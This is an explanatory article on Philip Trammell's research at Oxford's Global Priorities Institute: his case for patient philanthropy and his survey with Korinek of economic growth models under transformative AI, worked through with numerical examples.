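# Philip Trammell at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, 2018 to 2023

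## Trammell, the Global Priorities Institute and the economics behind his work

Philip Trammell is an economist who works on long-run growth, artificial intelligence and the timing of charitable giving. By the end of 2020, while still a graduate student at Oxford, he had written two works that attracted interest outside his department. In "Discounting for Patient Philanthropists" he argues that donors who do not discount future welfare should usually invest now and give much later. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), written with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, surveys what economists' models imply for growth and wages if AI can take over much of human work.

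He wrote both at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), an Oxford research institute for philosophy, economics and psychology that opened in early 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. According to its own *History of GPI*, it aimed to work on unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, understood impartially, and to get other academics to work on them too. The institute had close ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they help most. By the end of GPI's first full academic year, Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, had given it £2.5 million, and other private donors had given £3 million.

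Philosophers dominated the Global Priorities Institute at first. Its report on 2018–19 describes a post-PhD research team with no economists and a strong wish to hire some. Trammell did not yet have a doctorate, but he co-wrote *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2019) with the philosophers Hilary Greaves, the founding director, and William MacAskill, and with Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, later the institute's assistant director for economics. The agenda centres on what it calls the longtermism paradigm. On this view, all the consequences of an action count, including the indirect ones, and a given harm or benefit counts equally whenever it occurs. Since sentient life could last a very long time, the best action today might then be the one with the best effects on the far future. Greaves and her colleagues treated the equal weighting of future welfare as an open question.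 They noted a substantial literature on both sides of whether public policy should give future welfare full weight, and listed the question for further research.

Trammell's dates at GPI have to be pieced together from several sources. He graduated from Brown University in 2015 with degrees in economics and mathematics. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*, a podcast interview recorded some months before its release in March 2020, the host introduces him as having spent the past year at the institute, which puts his arrival around late 2018. According to Forethought's page on its 2019 Global Priorities Fellows, he was studying philanthropic trusts that would grow for centuries before paying out. He was a research associate in May 2021, according to Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative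 AI* (2021). A June 2022 copy of the institute's staff page lists him as both a research affiliate and an Atkinson Scholar, a recipient of the institute's award for doctoral students in economics.

Trammell's affiliation with the institute and his doctoral studies continued into 2024. Oxford Talks lists him as a speaker at a student workshop on 3 May 2024, and his doctoral thesis, *Public goods in the short and long term*, dates from the same year. He then took a postdoctoral post at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, working with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones. He is now a research scholar there and a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies the course of AI progress.

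Trammell's other papers from his Oxford years include *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, which appeared online in 2019 and in the journal *Synthese* in 2021. It concerns a person who is unsure which rule for making decisions is correct, unsure how to choose between the rules, and so on without end. Trammell proves that under certain conditions this regress still settles on a definite value for each option. In a 2021 working paper, *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, he models funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. He finds that in the simplest settings the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing late.

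Leopold Aschenbrenner was the sole author of an early version of "Existential Risk and Growth", in which he thanks Trammell for his mentorship. GPI issued a first version as a working paper in 2020 and the joint paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), four years later. The two authors ask whether faster technological progress makes a civilisation-ending catastrophe more or less likely over the whole of the future. They conclude that it usually makes one less likely, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. The conclusion can fail if policy is bad enough, or if acceleration itself adds enough risk. They have kept revising the paper, and a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), includes the abstract of a new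 version from December 2025.

### Weighing money now against money later

The work on giving starts from compound interest, the growth of savings when each year's interest earns interest of its own. A saver who leaves $1,000 in an account at 5% has $1,050 after one year and $1,102.50 after two, and the odd $2.50 is interest on the first year's interest. After *t* years at a rate *r* the money has multiplied by (1 + *r*)^*t*. Wiblin and colleagues use the same $1,000 to introduce Trammell's idea: at 5% it becomes $125,000 in a century and $17 million in two. (The first figure is a little low. The formula gives about $131,500.)

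Over such long periods, a small change in the rate of return makes a large difference. Trammell points out in the interview that US shares have returned over 7% a year for the past hundred years. At 7%, money grows about 870-fold in a century, compared with roughly 130-fold at 5%. He grants that such returns may not last, and that doing good may become more expensive in the meantime.

Trammell uses land prices to illustrate that markets heavily discount the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so the right to the land from year 100 onwards costs only about 10%. If rents never changed, this split would imply that buyers discount future rents by about 2.3% a year. If buyers expect rents to rise, the implied rate is higher.

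One possible reason to discount the future is **pure time preference**, which means valuing welfare less merely because it comes later. Someone has a pure time preference if they would rather have a toothache next month than today, even though it will hurt just as much and is just as certain to come. Risk and higher future income are also reasons to prefer a benefit sooner, and neither requires pure time preference. Someone may use a restaurant voucher now because the restaurant may close, and a student may value £50 more today than after her first pay cheque because she will be richer by then.

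The **discount rate**, written δ, is the yearly rate at which a funder marks down future welfare. It combines pure time preference with the risk that the funds or the people they are meant for will be gone. A donor with no pure time preference who sees a 0.1% chance each year of losing the fund still has a δ of about 0.1%. A patient philanthropist in Trammell's sense is a donor with little or no pure time preference, and so a lower δ than most investors and other donors.

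This number makes a large difference in climate economics. The economist Eva Vivalt, who succeeded Greaves as GPI's director, contrasts the 0.1% in Nicholas Stern's review for the British government with the 3% that William Nordhaus prefers. Welfare a hundred years away keeps about 90% of its weight at 0.1%, but only about 5% at 3%. Vivalt sees no reason to treat future people differently from people today, but accepts a positive δ because a nuclear war or some other disaster might prevent future people from existing.

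The giving model also uses the **inverse elasticity of intertemporal substitution**, or η, which measures how fast the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises. In the usual formula, the value of one more pound when spending is already *c* is proportional to *c*^(−η). With η = 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next pound. With η = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter, and with η = 0, the next pound is always worth as much as the last. The name refers to how η affects plans over time. A funder with a high η wants to keep spending fairly even from year to year, and high interest rates do little to change that.

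The Ramsey equation, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, ties these numbers together. Suppose a funder holds back one pound until next year. It grows to 1 + *r* pounds, but she marks each of them down by δ for the delay and by roughly η*g* because her spending will have grown at the rate *g* and an extra pound will do less. She has no reason to shift money in either direction when the gain and the markdowns balance:

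*r* ≈ δ + η*g*

With a return of 5% and η = 1, a funder with a δ of 3% should let her spending grow by about 2% a year, and one with a δ of 0.1% by about 4.9%. Spending that grows faster has to start lower, so the second funder spends less now and saves more. Vivalt also concludes from the equation that with a modest δ, it makes sense to invest now and give later.

### How machines and workers share what they produce

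The growth survey's basic tool is the **production function**, a rule that gives the amount of output from the amounts of inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves for each combination of ovens and bakers. For a whole economy, Trammell and Korinek write *Y* = *F*(*AK*, *BL*), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and so on), *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* are levels of technology. A rise in *A* has the same effect on output as adding capital, and a rise in *B* has the same effect as adding workers.

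They assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. A second earth with the same people and machines would presumably produce as much as the first. They also assume that each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it would add, because firms compete for inputs. If a baker adds £100 a day to a bakery's takings but earns only £80, a rival bakery will offer more. Under these two assumptions, wages and capital income add up exactly to total output. The **labour share** is the fraction of output paid as wages. If a bakery has £1,000 left after buying flour and pays £650 of it to its bakers, its labour share is 65%.

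How that share changes as machines become plentiful depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how readily one input replaces another. If ovens become 1% cheaper relative to bakers and bakeries respond by using 2% more ovens per baker, the elasticity is 2. Conversely, at an elasticity of 2, having 1% more ovens per baker lowers their relative price by only 0.5%, so the owners of ovens receive a larger share of income. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 2% and their share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek give food as an example of low elasticity, since people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was much scarcer. The opposite happened with factory-made and handmade goods. As factory goods became abundant after the Industrial Revolution, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

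For the algebra they rescale the elasticity ε into the **substitution parameter**, ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

| Elasticity ε | ρ | Everyday case | Income share of an input that becomes more plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | left and right shoes | falls |
| between 0 and 1 | negative (gross complements) | food and other goods | falls |
| 1 | 0 | a household that always spends a third of its income on rent | stays the same |
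| above 1 | between 0 and 1 (gross substitutes) | factory-made and handmade goods | rises |
| infinite | 1 | identical petrol from two stations | rises |

If ρ is the same whatever the amounts of capital and labour, and is not zero, the production function takes the form

*Y* = [(*AK*)^ρ + (*BL*)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and the labour share is (*BL*/*Y*)^ρ. Some small numbers show how much turns on ρ. Set *A*, *B* and *L* to 1 and let capital rise from 1 to 9.

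With ρ = −1, output rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the labour share from 50% to 90%. Adding more capital never raises output above 1, because there are not enough workers to use it. With ρ = 0.5, output rises from 4 to 16, the labour share falls from 50% to 25%, and more capital keeps raising output without limit. The wage rises in both cases, from 0.25 to 0.81 in the first and from 2 to 4 in the second, so a falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling wages.

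Trammell and Korinek report that estimates for capital and labour, from a variety of periods and settings, put ρ substantially below zero. Given this, it seems odd that output per person in industrialised countries has long grown at a roughly constant rate, and that the labour share has stayed roughly constant at about two thirds. Economists call these regularities **Kaldor facts**, after Nicholas Kaldor, who around 1960 included them in a longer list of stylised facts about growth. Trammell and Korinek ask when AI would cause one or both to stop holding.

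Capital per worker has grown enormously. With a negative ρ, that alone should have halted growth and driven capital's share of income towards zero, as in the first example. The standard explanation, which the survey takes from a 1961 result by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa, is that technology has been multiplying labour. If ρ is again −1 and *B* rises to 9 along with capital, output is 4.5, nine times its starting level. The labour share is back at 50%, and the wage has also risen ninefold. If *B* grows steadily and people save enough for capital to keep pace, output per person and wages grow at the same rate as *B*, and the shares stay constant.

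This reproduces both facts, but only by assuming the growth in *B*. Trammell and Korinek say that the causes of technology growth remain highly uncertain, and that a model of this kind, which economists call exogenous, is not meant to explain them.

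## "Discounting for Patient Philanthropists": the case for investing before giving

Interest rates partly reflect impatience, so a donor who is less impatient than everyone else can do more good by investing before giving. Trammell (2018) illustrated this in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference). Suppose investments return 7% a year. If investors valued their future welfare as much as their present welfare, they would save until £1.07 next year did them as much good as £1 now. The cost of a unit of welfare would then rise by 7% a year, and a donor would gain nothing by waiting. But if investors discount next year's welfare by 2%, they accept a 7% return when that cost is rising by only about 5%. A donor who doesn't discount future welfare can then invest at 7% and buy about 2% more welfare next year.

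Over a century the gap compounds to (1.07/1.05)^100, so the donor can do about 6.6 times as much good by waiting.

Trammell aimed this argument at donors who plan to raise welfare around the time they spend their money. He left out research funding. He thought most effective altruists had a bigger reason to wait, since they still had so much to learn about where to give.

The cost of some ways of doing good rises faster than 5% a year. A commenter on the post passed on an argument from Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell that childhood vaccination was cheap in the 1960s, but donors have since paid for the easy cases, and many of the children still unvaccinated live in places like war zones. Trammell accepts that this can be a reason to give this year, but denies that the cost of the best option can rise this fast forever. A donor can always give money to ordinary investors to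 spend on themselves, and the cost of improving welfare that way rises at only 5% a year. An option whose cost kept rising faster would eventually do less good per dollar than giving to investors.

He later gave the argument a specific timescale. If people get 2% richer each year while a fund earns 4.4%, then after 279 years investors in rich countries will be 250 times richer than today and the fund will be 165,000 times bigger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that giving the fund to these very rich people would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest now. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it only as a lower bound on what waiting can achieve. The argument also relies on a utilitarian view that gives no extra weight to the badly off, and it assumes that extra consumption still matters at least a little to people that rich.

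Trammell argues that the chance to invest on such terms must end at some point, so the donor should not invest for ever, even though the argument taken literally seems to recommend it. For example, someone may be about to seize the fund, or the world may get so rich that good investments run out. If the only threat were the end of the world, the donor should wait for "one massive act of charity on the last day". A more ordinary reason to start spending is that a fund can get so large that its next pound does much less good than its first.

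### One funder, and how much turns on η

Michael Dickens, in the 2020 essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, gives the best spending schedule for a fund that supports its cause alone, in a form he credits to Trammell. It follows from the Ramsey equation. If the fund earns *r* and its owner has a discount rate of δ, her spending should grow at (*r* − δ)/η a year. For the fund to grow at the same pace, she can take out only the rest of the return, and *r* − (*r* − δ)/η comes to

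(*r*η − *r* + δ)/η

This is the fraction of the fund she spends each year, and it stays the same for ever. For a fund of £1 billion earning 5%:

| δ | η | Spending in the first year | Growth of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | £1m | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | £25.5m | 2.45% |
| 3% | 1 | £30m | 2% |
| 3% | 2 | £40m | 1% |

With η = 1, the fraction of her money a funder spends each year is simply δ. The patient funder starts by spending a thirtieth as much as the impatient one and takes about 117 years to overtake her. With η = 2, she starts by spending nearly two thirds as much and overtakes in about 31 years. The advice to invest nearly everything therefore applies when η is close to 1. When η is 2, a patient funder spends about 2.5% of her money a year, which is cautious but not radical.

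When η is below 1, the formula can break down. With η = 0.9 and δ = 0.1%, it gives a negative number because the funder can improve on any schedule by waiting longer, so no schedule is best.

Donors disagree on the right value. Open Philanthropy has used 1 and GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59, according to a more recent forum post, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*. At 1.59, the patient funder would spend about £19 million in the first year.

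Whether δ stays constant also matters. Dickens looked at cases where it falls over time. In one model, a high δ today barely raises current spending above its long-run rate. In another, taken from Trammell's paper, the funder may spend at a rate equal to today's δ, however low δ later falls.

### Sharing a cause with less patient funders

Most causes have several funders. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) considers a patient philanthropist alongside other funders who care about the same cause but are less patient. Their presence considerably strengthens the case for waiting.

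Two hypothetical funders have £1 billion each, a return of 5% and η = 2. The patient funder has a δ of 0.1% and the impatient funder a δ of 3%. While the impatient funder is spending, he increases his spending by 1% a year. The patient funder would prefer 2.45%, so she thinks the early years get too much money and the later ones too little. By her values, a pound does 2.9% more good for each year she holds it back during this period, so she spends nothing. He leaves the later years to her because, by his values, they get too much money once she is spending. If both fix their plans at the start, he runs out of money after about 24 years, and she takes over with £3.25 billion. Her first year of spending has to match his last, or one of them would want to shift money from one side of the handover to the other. With η = 1, he runs out after about 114 years, and she takes over with about £306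 billion.

The impatient funder benefits from this. He would spend £40 million in the first year if he were alone, but with a patient partner waiting he can start at about £65 million. Because he moves first, he can go further. If he spends all his money in 15 years, she can't get it back, and she cares too much about the cause to leave it with nothing. In the 2021 paper on public goods, Trammell calls this the less patient side's "first-mover advantage". The 2020 paper gives the patient funder a partial answer, which is to subsidise her partner for spending later. Trammell finds that she often does best to invest everything until she can afford subsidies large enough to produce the spending schedule she wants.

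In both papers, a patient funder gains most, relative to her budget, when she is small. In the example with η = 2, a pound held until the handover does about twice as much good as a pound spent at the start. If she has a hundredth of his money, she has to wait about 127 years, but the pound then does 39 times as much good. A small funder takes longer to reach the size at which her own spending drives down the value of the next pound, and the gain compounds throughout. As her share approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit.

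The hundred-year lease is a market example of the same thing. If owning land from year 100 onwards costs a tenth of the full price, someone who can afford one plot outright could instead buy ten that become hers in year 100. If the same ratio held for another century, she could have a hundred from year 200. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell uses this example to show how patient people can gain more control over the long term by leaving the near term to the impatient, though he doesn't think land is the best investment. He adds that this can't go on forever, since patient owners would eventually hold most of the world's assets and interest rates would fall, which makes the present a good time to save.

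Payout rules interfere with this strategy. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets a year. When η = 1, a funder with a δ of 5% would choose to spend that much, so the rule makes a patient foundation act less patiently than the impatient funder in the table. If the foundation earns 5%, it never grows and never becomes the dominant funder. Trammell applies his results to the debate over such minimums, and they imply that a rule like this reduces the impact of small patient funders the most, relative to what they could otherwise achieve.

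In a forum reply of April 2020, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient donor would wait about fifty years before giving if she shared a narrow cause with one other funder of equal size and ordinary impatience. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general would have to wait "maybe on the order of a thousand years", until she owned a large fraction of the world's wealth. He wrote that she would probably never reach that point, but that waiting would still maximize expected welfare. Many people will see that as a reason to doubt expected welfare as a guide.

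### Are investors really impatient?

The argument so far depends on interest rates containing some pure time preference. A commenter on the 2018 post asked why, if so, financial advisers talk to their clients about risk and never about impatience. Trammell called this a good point and said that a lack of pure time preference was the most likely way for his argument to fail. He cited Gabaix and Laibson (2017), who argue that apparent impatience may just reflect the greater uncertainty of later payoffs. But he also cited Clark and co-authors (2016) as evidence that impatience explains more of the differences in retirement saving than risk tolerance does. He suggested that advisers may also pick up on impatience indirectly when they ask how much a client wants to have by 65.

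By the time of the interview, Trammell had a second argument, which is that people care less about what happens to their descendants than about what happens to themselves. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this was perhaps the more important part. It is also easier to believe, since someone may value every year of her own life equally and still care less about her great-grandchildren than about herself. A donor who cares about both equally can gain from the difference.

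The gain may be smaller than the 7% return on shares suggests. Part of that return compensates investors, including donors, for bearing risk. The figure also comes from a market that survived. Wiblin pointed out that stock markets in countries such as Russia went to zero, and Trammell said that he avoids the 7% figure in the paper for this kind of reason. He thinks the argument holds with substantially lower returns, and it does as long as the part of the return that comes from other people's impatience is large enough to cover the fund's own risks.

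### Would the fund survive?

Those risks go into δ. Trammell took what he called a cursory look at foundations and similar institutions of the past thousand years that had clear values and were meant to last. He very tentatively estimated a 0.5% chance per year that such a fund loses its money or drifts from its purpose. Medieval religious orders that drifted, for example, had palaces two hundred years after taking vows of poverty.

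Dickens puts the chance of seizure much lower. Of 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, only Russia and China carried out a nationwide expropriation, a rate of about 0.05% a year when he weights countries by the size of their stock markets. Individuals seem far less reliable than institutions. From several surveys, he estimates that roughly 10% of effective altruists drift away each year. At that rate, a person who merely intends to give later should give now, or at least put the money where she can't take it back.

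A fund with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has a 61% chance of lasting a century and a 0.7% chance of lasting a millennium. Trammell replies that nobody knows the failure rate, and that this uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance of lasting a millennium rises to 18%, almost entirely because the rate might be 0.1%.

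The sharpest dispute is over Islamic charitable endowments, or waqfs. Founders intended them to last forever, and Trammell recalls that they came to hold between a tenth and about a quarter of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire. States eventually seized many of them. The essayist Gwern had cited such failures as evidence against perpetual charities. Trammell replied in the 2020 paper, suggesting that many failed charities may never have aimed at permanence and arguing that their failures were not independent. A single conquest can wipe out every waqf in a region. If one large waqf were split into a billion small ones that all fell together, counting each failure separately would badly underestimate the chance of survival.

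Gwern's reply, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, rejects both points. He writes that monasteries and temples were meant to last forever, and that Islamic law did not let waqf founders set an end date. He also argues that if a billion waqfs all fail, that reflects how durable waqfs are. He adds the example of Wellington R. Burt's estate, whose trustees lost about 75% of its real value over almost a century of American growth, with no scandal or seizure. Trammell responded that a billion linked failures are compatible with a fairly low yearly risk.

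Trammell is right that a conquest that ends a thousand endowments is statistically closer to one observation than to a thousand. That makes the historical record weaker evidence, but it doesn't support 0.5% over, say, 2%, and at 2% the whole advantage in the 2018 example is gone. Burt's estate raises a different problem, bad investing, which discussions of seizure and drift usually leave out.

A fund might also face more danger as it grows. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, worried that society would react strongly to patient funds that owned a large part of the economy. Trammell agreed that this was a risk. He preferred many separate funds to a single giant one, but noted that a large fund can spend more on protecting itself.

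### Could the recipients invest the money themselves?

In December 2025, Bouchard (2025) revisited the argument on the forum in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. Bouchard imagines a donor with $10 billion, which would grow to $8.68 trillion if invested at 7% for a hundred years. But the donor could give the money to poor people now, and they could invest it in the same index fund. They would end up with the same $8.68 trillion and control it throughout. If they would rather spend it on food and medicine, Bouchard thinks that is probably because spending it does them more good.

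The first reply came the same day from a user called groundsloth, who pointed out that the people a patient donor wants to help may not exist yet, and that money given to their great-grandparents reaches them only after each generation has spent some of it. Another user, David T, objected that this treats the earlier generations' spending as waste, and that poor households can often earn more than the stock market returns. In trials of cash transfers, he said, a metal roof that didn't need replacing every two years returned at least 19% a year. groundsloth answered that gains like this don't compound across generations at anything near market rates. Trammell had made much the same point in his interview with Wiblin and Lempel, saying that a family whose income rises by half will mostly consume the extra and won't find another such opportunity every year.

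Trammell joined the discussion on 29 December. He wrote that the post "doesn't respond to my own argument in any sense", because his argument starts from the claim that people are impatient, or care too little about their descendants. He thinks donors should serve the interests of both recipients and later generations, which means waiting longer than the recipients would choose. With this he answers the economic objection, but he also concedes the charge of paternalism that Bouchard had already made against groundsloth. Anyone who thinks poor people's own choices should decide the question will agree with Bouchard.

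On 31 December Bouchard replied that the post was a quick look at whether anyone should do this in practice, and was not meant to answer Trammell's work. Bouchard put the chance that governments would outlaw patient foundations that tried to grow as large as the arithmetic implies at about 100%. Trammell answered that day that he had speculated at length about many such considerations, and that they probably don't outweigh the central point, though they might.

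### If the future is richer

Bouchard also argues that saving a life could cost much more in the future. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves at least 1,818,000 people today. If the poorest countries are as rich in a hundred years as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save 1,157,000 people, or 36% fewer.

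Trammell called his argument entirely compatible with this, since it implies only that some later date, not necessarily a hundred years away, is probably better than today. Bouchard's figures partly support him. The cost of saving a life would have to rise by about 7.5% a year to go from $5,500 to $7.5 million. That is slightly more than the fund earns, and the cost can rise that fast only while poor countries are catching up. If it then rose by 2% a year, the fund would be able to save as many lives within ten years as giving today would have. This assumes that donors a century from now can still find lives to save at that price.

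Actual income growth among the poorest has been slower. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* reports that income at the world's 10th percentile grew by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years, while global shares returned about 5.2% a year over the past 125. With η = 1, waiting a century would multiply the good a small cash gift does by about 12. With GiveWell's η of 1.59, the multiple would be about 2.6, and with η = 2 the gain disappears. These figures are for cash. One commenter on the post objected that waiting looks worse if the best health programmes run out of cheap opportunities faster than incomes rise.

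### If the present matters most

A donor may also expect money to have unusual influence now. MacAskill examined this question in a 2019 essay, "Are we living at the most influential time in history?" Wiblin and colleagues summarise the argument this way: humanity could last another million centuries, so before considering any evidence, the chance that this century matters most is about one in a million. Evidence can raise that number, but people are biased towards thinking their own time is special. In the comments, Toby Ord, Carl Shulman and others argued for a much higher starting probability, partly because earlier centuries can shape later ones. Wiblin ended up at perhaps 10%.

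Trammell thinks a flat one in a million is too low a probability that this century is the most important, but he doesn't think the decision depends on it. Because funds erode, this century would only need to be the most important of the next ten or so to justify spending now, and he isn't convinced that it is. But investments can grow a lot within a century, so this year or decade has to stand out to justify spending now. Even if the next 400 years were all equally critical, he would still invest, because a donor would have far more to spend in year 350.

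Jason, another participant in the 2025 exchange, gave the example of someone in 1900 who wants to promote gay rights. He thought money spent then would have achieved little, and the donor would have done better to wait until attitudes began to shift. Bouchard disagreed, arguing that attitudes shift because people work to change them, so a donor who waits leaves others to pay for the early work.

Trammell thinks higher interest rates offset much of the case for spending early because of extinction risk. If everyone knows that there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that ends humanity, lenders will want an extra 1% in interest, which makes up for the chance that the money never gets used. In his April 2020 reply, he limited this argument to donors who fund something other than reducing extinction risk, or who can lower the risk only for a year at a time. Someone who can lower it permanently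 has a reason to act early. Donors also get no extra interest for a risk that they believe in but investors ignore. Interest rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis, which Trammell attributes to people not knowing how risky it was.

Trammell conceded the most on artificial intelligence. He told Wiblin and colleagues that AI could raise returns on savings and help institutions keep to their purpose, which would favour waiting. But it could also end humanity, or make everyone so rich that philanthropists would have little left to do. He agreed that donors who expected transformative AI within the next decade had "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". For those who expected it later, he thought the answer was unclear.

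## "Economic Growth under Transformative AI": what the survey's models imply

Trammell had suggested in his interview with Wiblin and Lempel that AI might raise the return on savings or make everyone rich. Both possibilities depend on how AI would affect economic growth. In October 2020, GPI published his survey with Korinek of economists' models of that effect. Wages soar in some of these models and fall to nothing in others. Trammell and Korinek put the models into one notation, simplifying some, to find which assumptions account for the different results for growth, wages and the labour share.

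The survey's models don't show how likely any outcome is. In the 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek refer readers who want an estimate to the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. If AI that matches skilled humans at every cognitive task arrives this century, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance that growth becomes at least ten times faster.

The survey borrows two terms from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some finite date. This can happen, for example, if each doubling of technology also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

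Basic physics rules this out, along with endless exponential growth. Trammell and Korinek treat both explosions as approximations to a path the economy might follow until it runs short of land, energy or another resource.

### Machines that build machines

Today machines and workers are gross complements, so extra machines achieve little without better technology for workers. The simplest way to model the opposite case is to let machines do everything workers do:

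*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Trammell and Korinek point out in the 2025 revision that *A* is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose *A* is 0.5, there are 100 machines, and workers produce 100 units a year. Output is 150 and the labour share is 67%. If people invest a fifth of output in new machines and none wear out, output grows by 10% a year without any new technology. After 37 years, output is about 5,100. Workers still produce and earn 100, which is 2% of the total.

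If *A* also improves, the growth rate keeps rising, which is a Type I explosion. Growth still accelerates and the labour share falls to zero if machines are gross rather than perfect substitutes for labour, with ρ permanently above zero.

People might respond to such riches by saving less, but the Ramsey equation limits how much less. Savers want their consumption to grow at (*r* − δ)/η a year, and *r* here equals *A*, so they want ever faster growth as *A* rises. The growth explosion would stop only if η also rose without limit, and quickly enough.

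The GPI paper includes a counterexample from Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff. In their model, the young do all the saving, out of wages, and the old spend everything they have. Better robots cut wages, so the young invest less and output falls. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages actually save less than people who live mainly on capital, so moving income from wages to capital should raise saving, if anything.

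The labour share can also stay constant while consumption grows very fast if machines can build machines but consumer goods still require workers, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on that exact value.

Even if machines that could do every job stayed expensive, companies would start building them once wages had risen far enough. Trammell and Korinek infer from this that rapid growth and a plummeting labour share will probably come eventually, whether or not they come soon.

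### Adding land

Land can't be built, so it puts a brake on the process. Suppose owners of land and other natural resources always receive a fixed share of income. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, and in time people accumulate 1% more capital. If capital's share of income is α, this raises output by another α%, which leads to more capital, and so on. The total gives the long-run growth rate:

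*g*_Y = *g*_A/(1 − α)

Here *g*_Y is the growth rate of output, *g*_A is the growth rate of technology, and the population is constant. At a capital share of 33%, technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of about 1.5% a year. If machines take over all work and land's share of income is 5%, capital's share rises to 95% and output grows by 20% a year, about 13 times as fast.

The result is sensitive to land's share. If land received 10%, growth would rise only to 10% a year. Trammell and Korinek justify the 5% with evidence that natural resources now receive less than that and that their share isn't noticeably rising. They add that humanity uses energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

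The bigger assumption is that the natural resource share stays fixed. If natural resources are gross complements to everything else, their share rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and growth stalls. In a footnote, Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier over longer periods. They suggest that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources better. A sudden boom might leave little time to find more.

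The GPI paper already had a land model, adapted from one by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's version, the cost of capital halves every two years, and growth jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheaper than workers.

### Automating one task at a time

Actual automation usually replaces some tasks and leaves others. The survey's main model of this comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones, who build on earlier work by Joseph Zeira. Output requires many tasks that are gross complements, and machines can do a fraction *b* of them. With ρ = −1 and enough machines,

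*Y* = 1/[*b*²/*K* + (1 − *b*)²/*L*]

For one worker and 100 machines, where a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do, the formula gives:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 | 99% |
| 75% | 14.7 | 13.5 | 92% |
| 90% | 55.2 | 30.5 | 55% |
| 95% | 86.8 | 18.8 | 22% |
| 99% | 101 | 1.0 | 1% |
| all | 101 | 1 | 1% |

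At first, automation makes the worker more valuable, because the tasks that only a human can do limit output and the worker can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them. This has the same effect as labour-augmenting technology, the rise in *B* that sustains wage growth in the standard model. With abundant capital and ρ = −1, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year raises wages by about 2% a year, roughly the historical rate. In the GPI paper, Trammell and Korinek mention the view that automation has driven wage growth for centuries and that AI would just continue the trend.

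When machines can do 99% of the tasks, the worker supplies about as much labour to each remaining task as the machines do to each of theirs. Human work is no longer the bottleneck, and another worker is worth about the same as another machine.

More capital delays the fall in wages. With 10,000 machines, the wage peaks at about 2,550 when machines can do 99% of the tasks, but it still drops to 1 when they can do all of them.

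Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted a similar model to economic data in 2024 and found that wages rise and then fall as automation reaches 100%. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, but not the fall. The wage after full automation depends on how productive a worker is compared with a machine that can do the same job, and the same data are compatible with many values of this relative productivity.

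Workers have often moved into tasks that didn't exist before, such as web development. Trammell and Korinek accept that this makes full automation further off than a count of today's tasks suggests. But they think workers can't keep doing this forever, because people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

### Automating research

So far technology has improved at a rate fixed from outside. In a **semi-endogenous growth** model, improvements come from research and ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs ever more research input. The growth rate of technology is proportional to

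*L*^λ/*A*^β

where *L* is the number of researchers and *A* the level of technology. A λ below 1 means that doubling the researchers less than doubles their output, for example because they duplicate each other's work. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth is steady when new researchers just make up for harder problems, at a rate of (λ/β)*g*_L, where *g*_L is the growth rate of the population.

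Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

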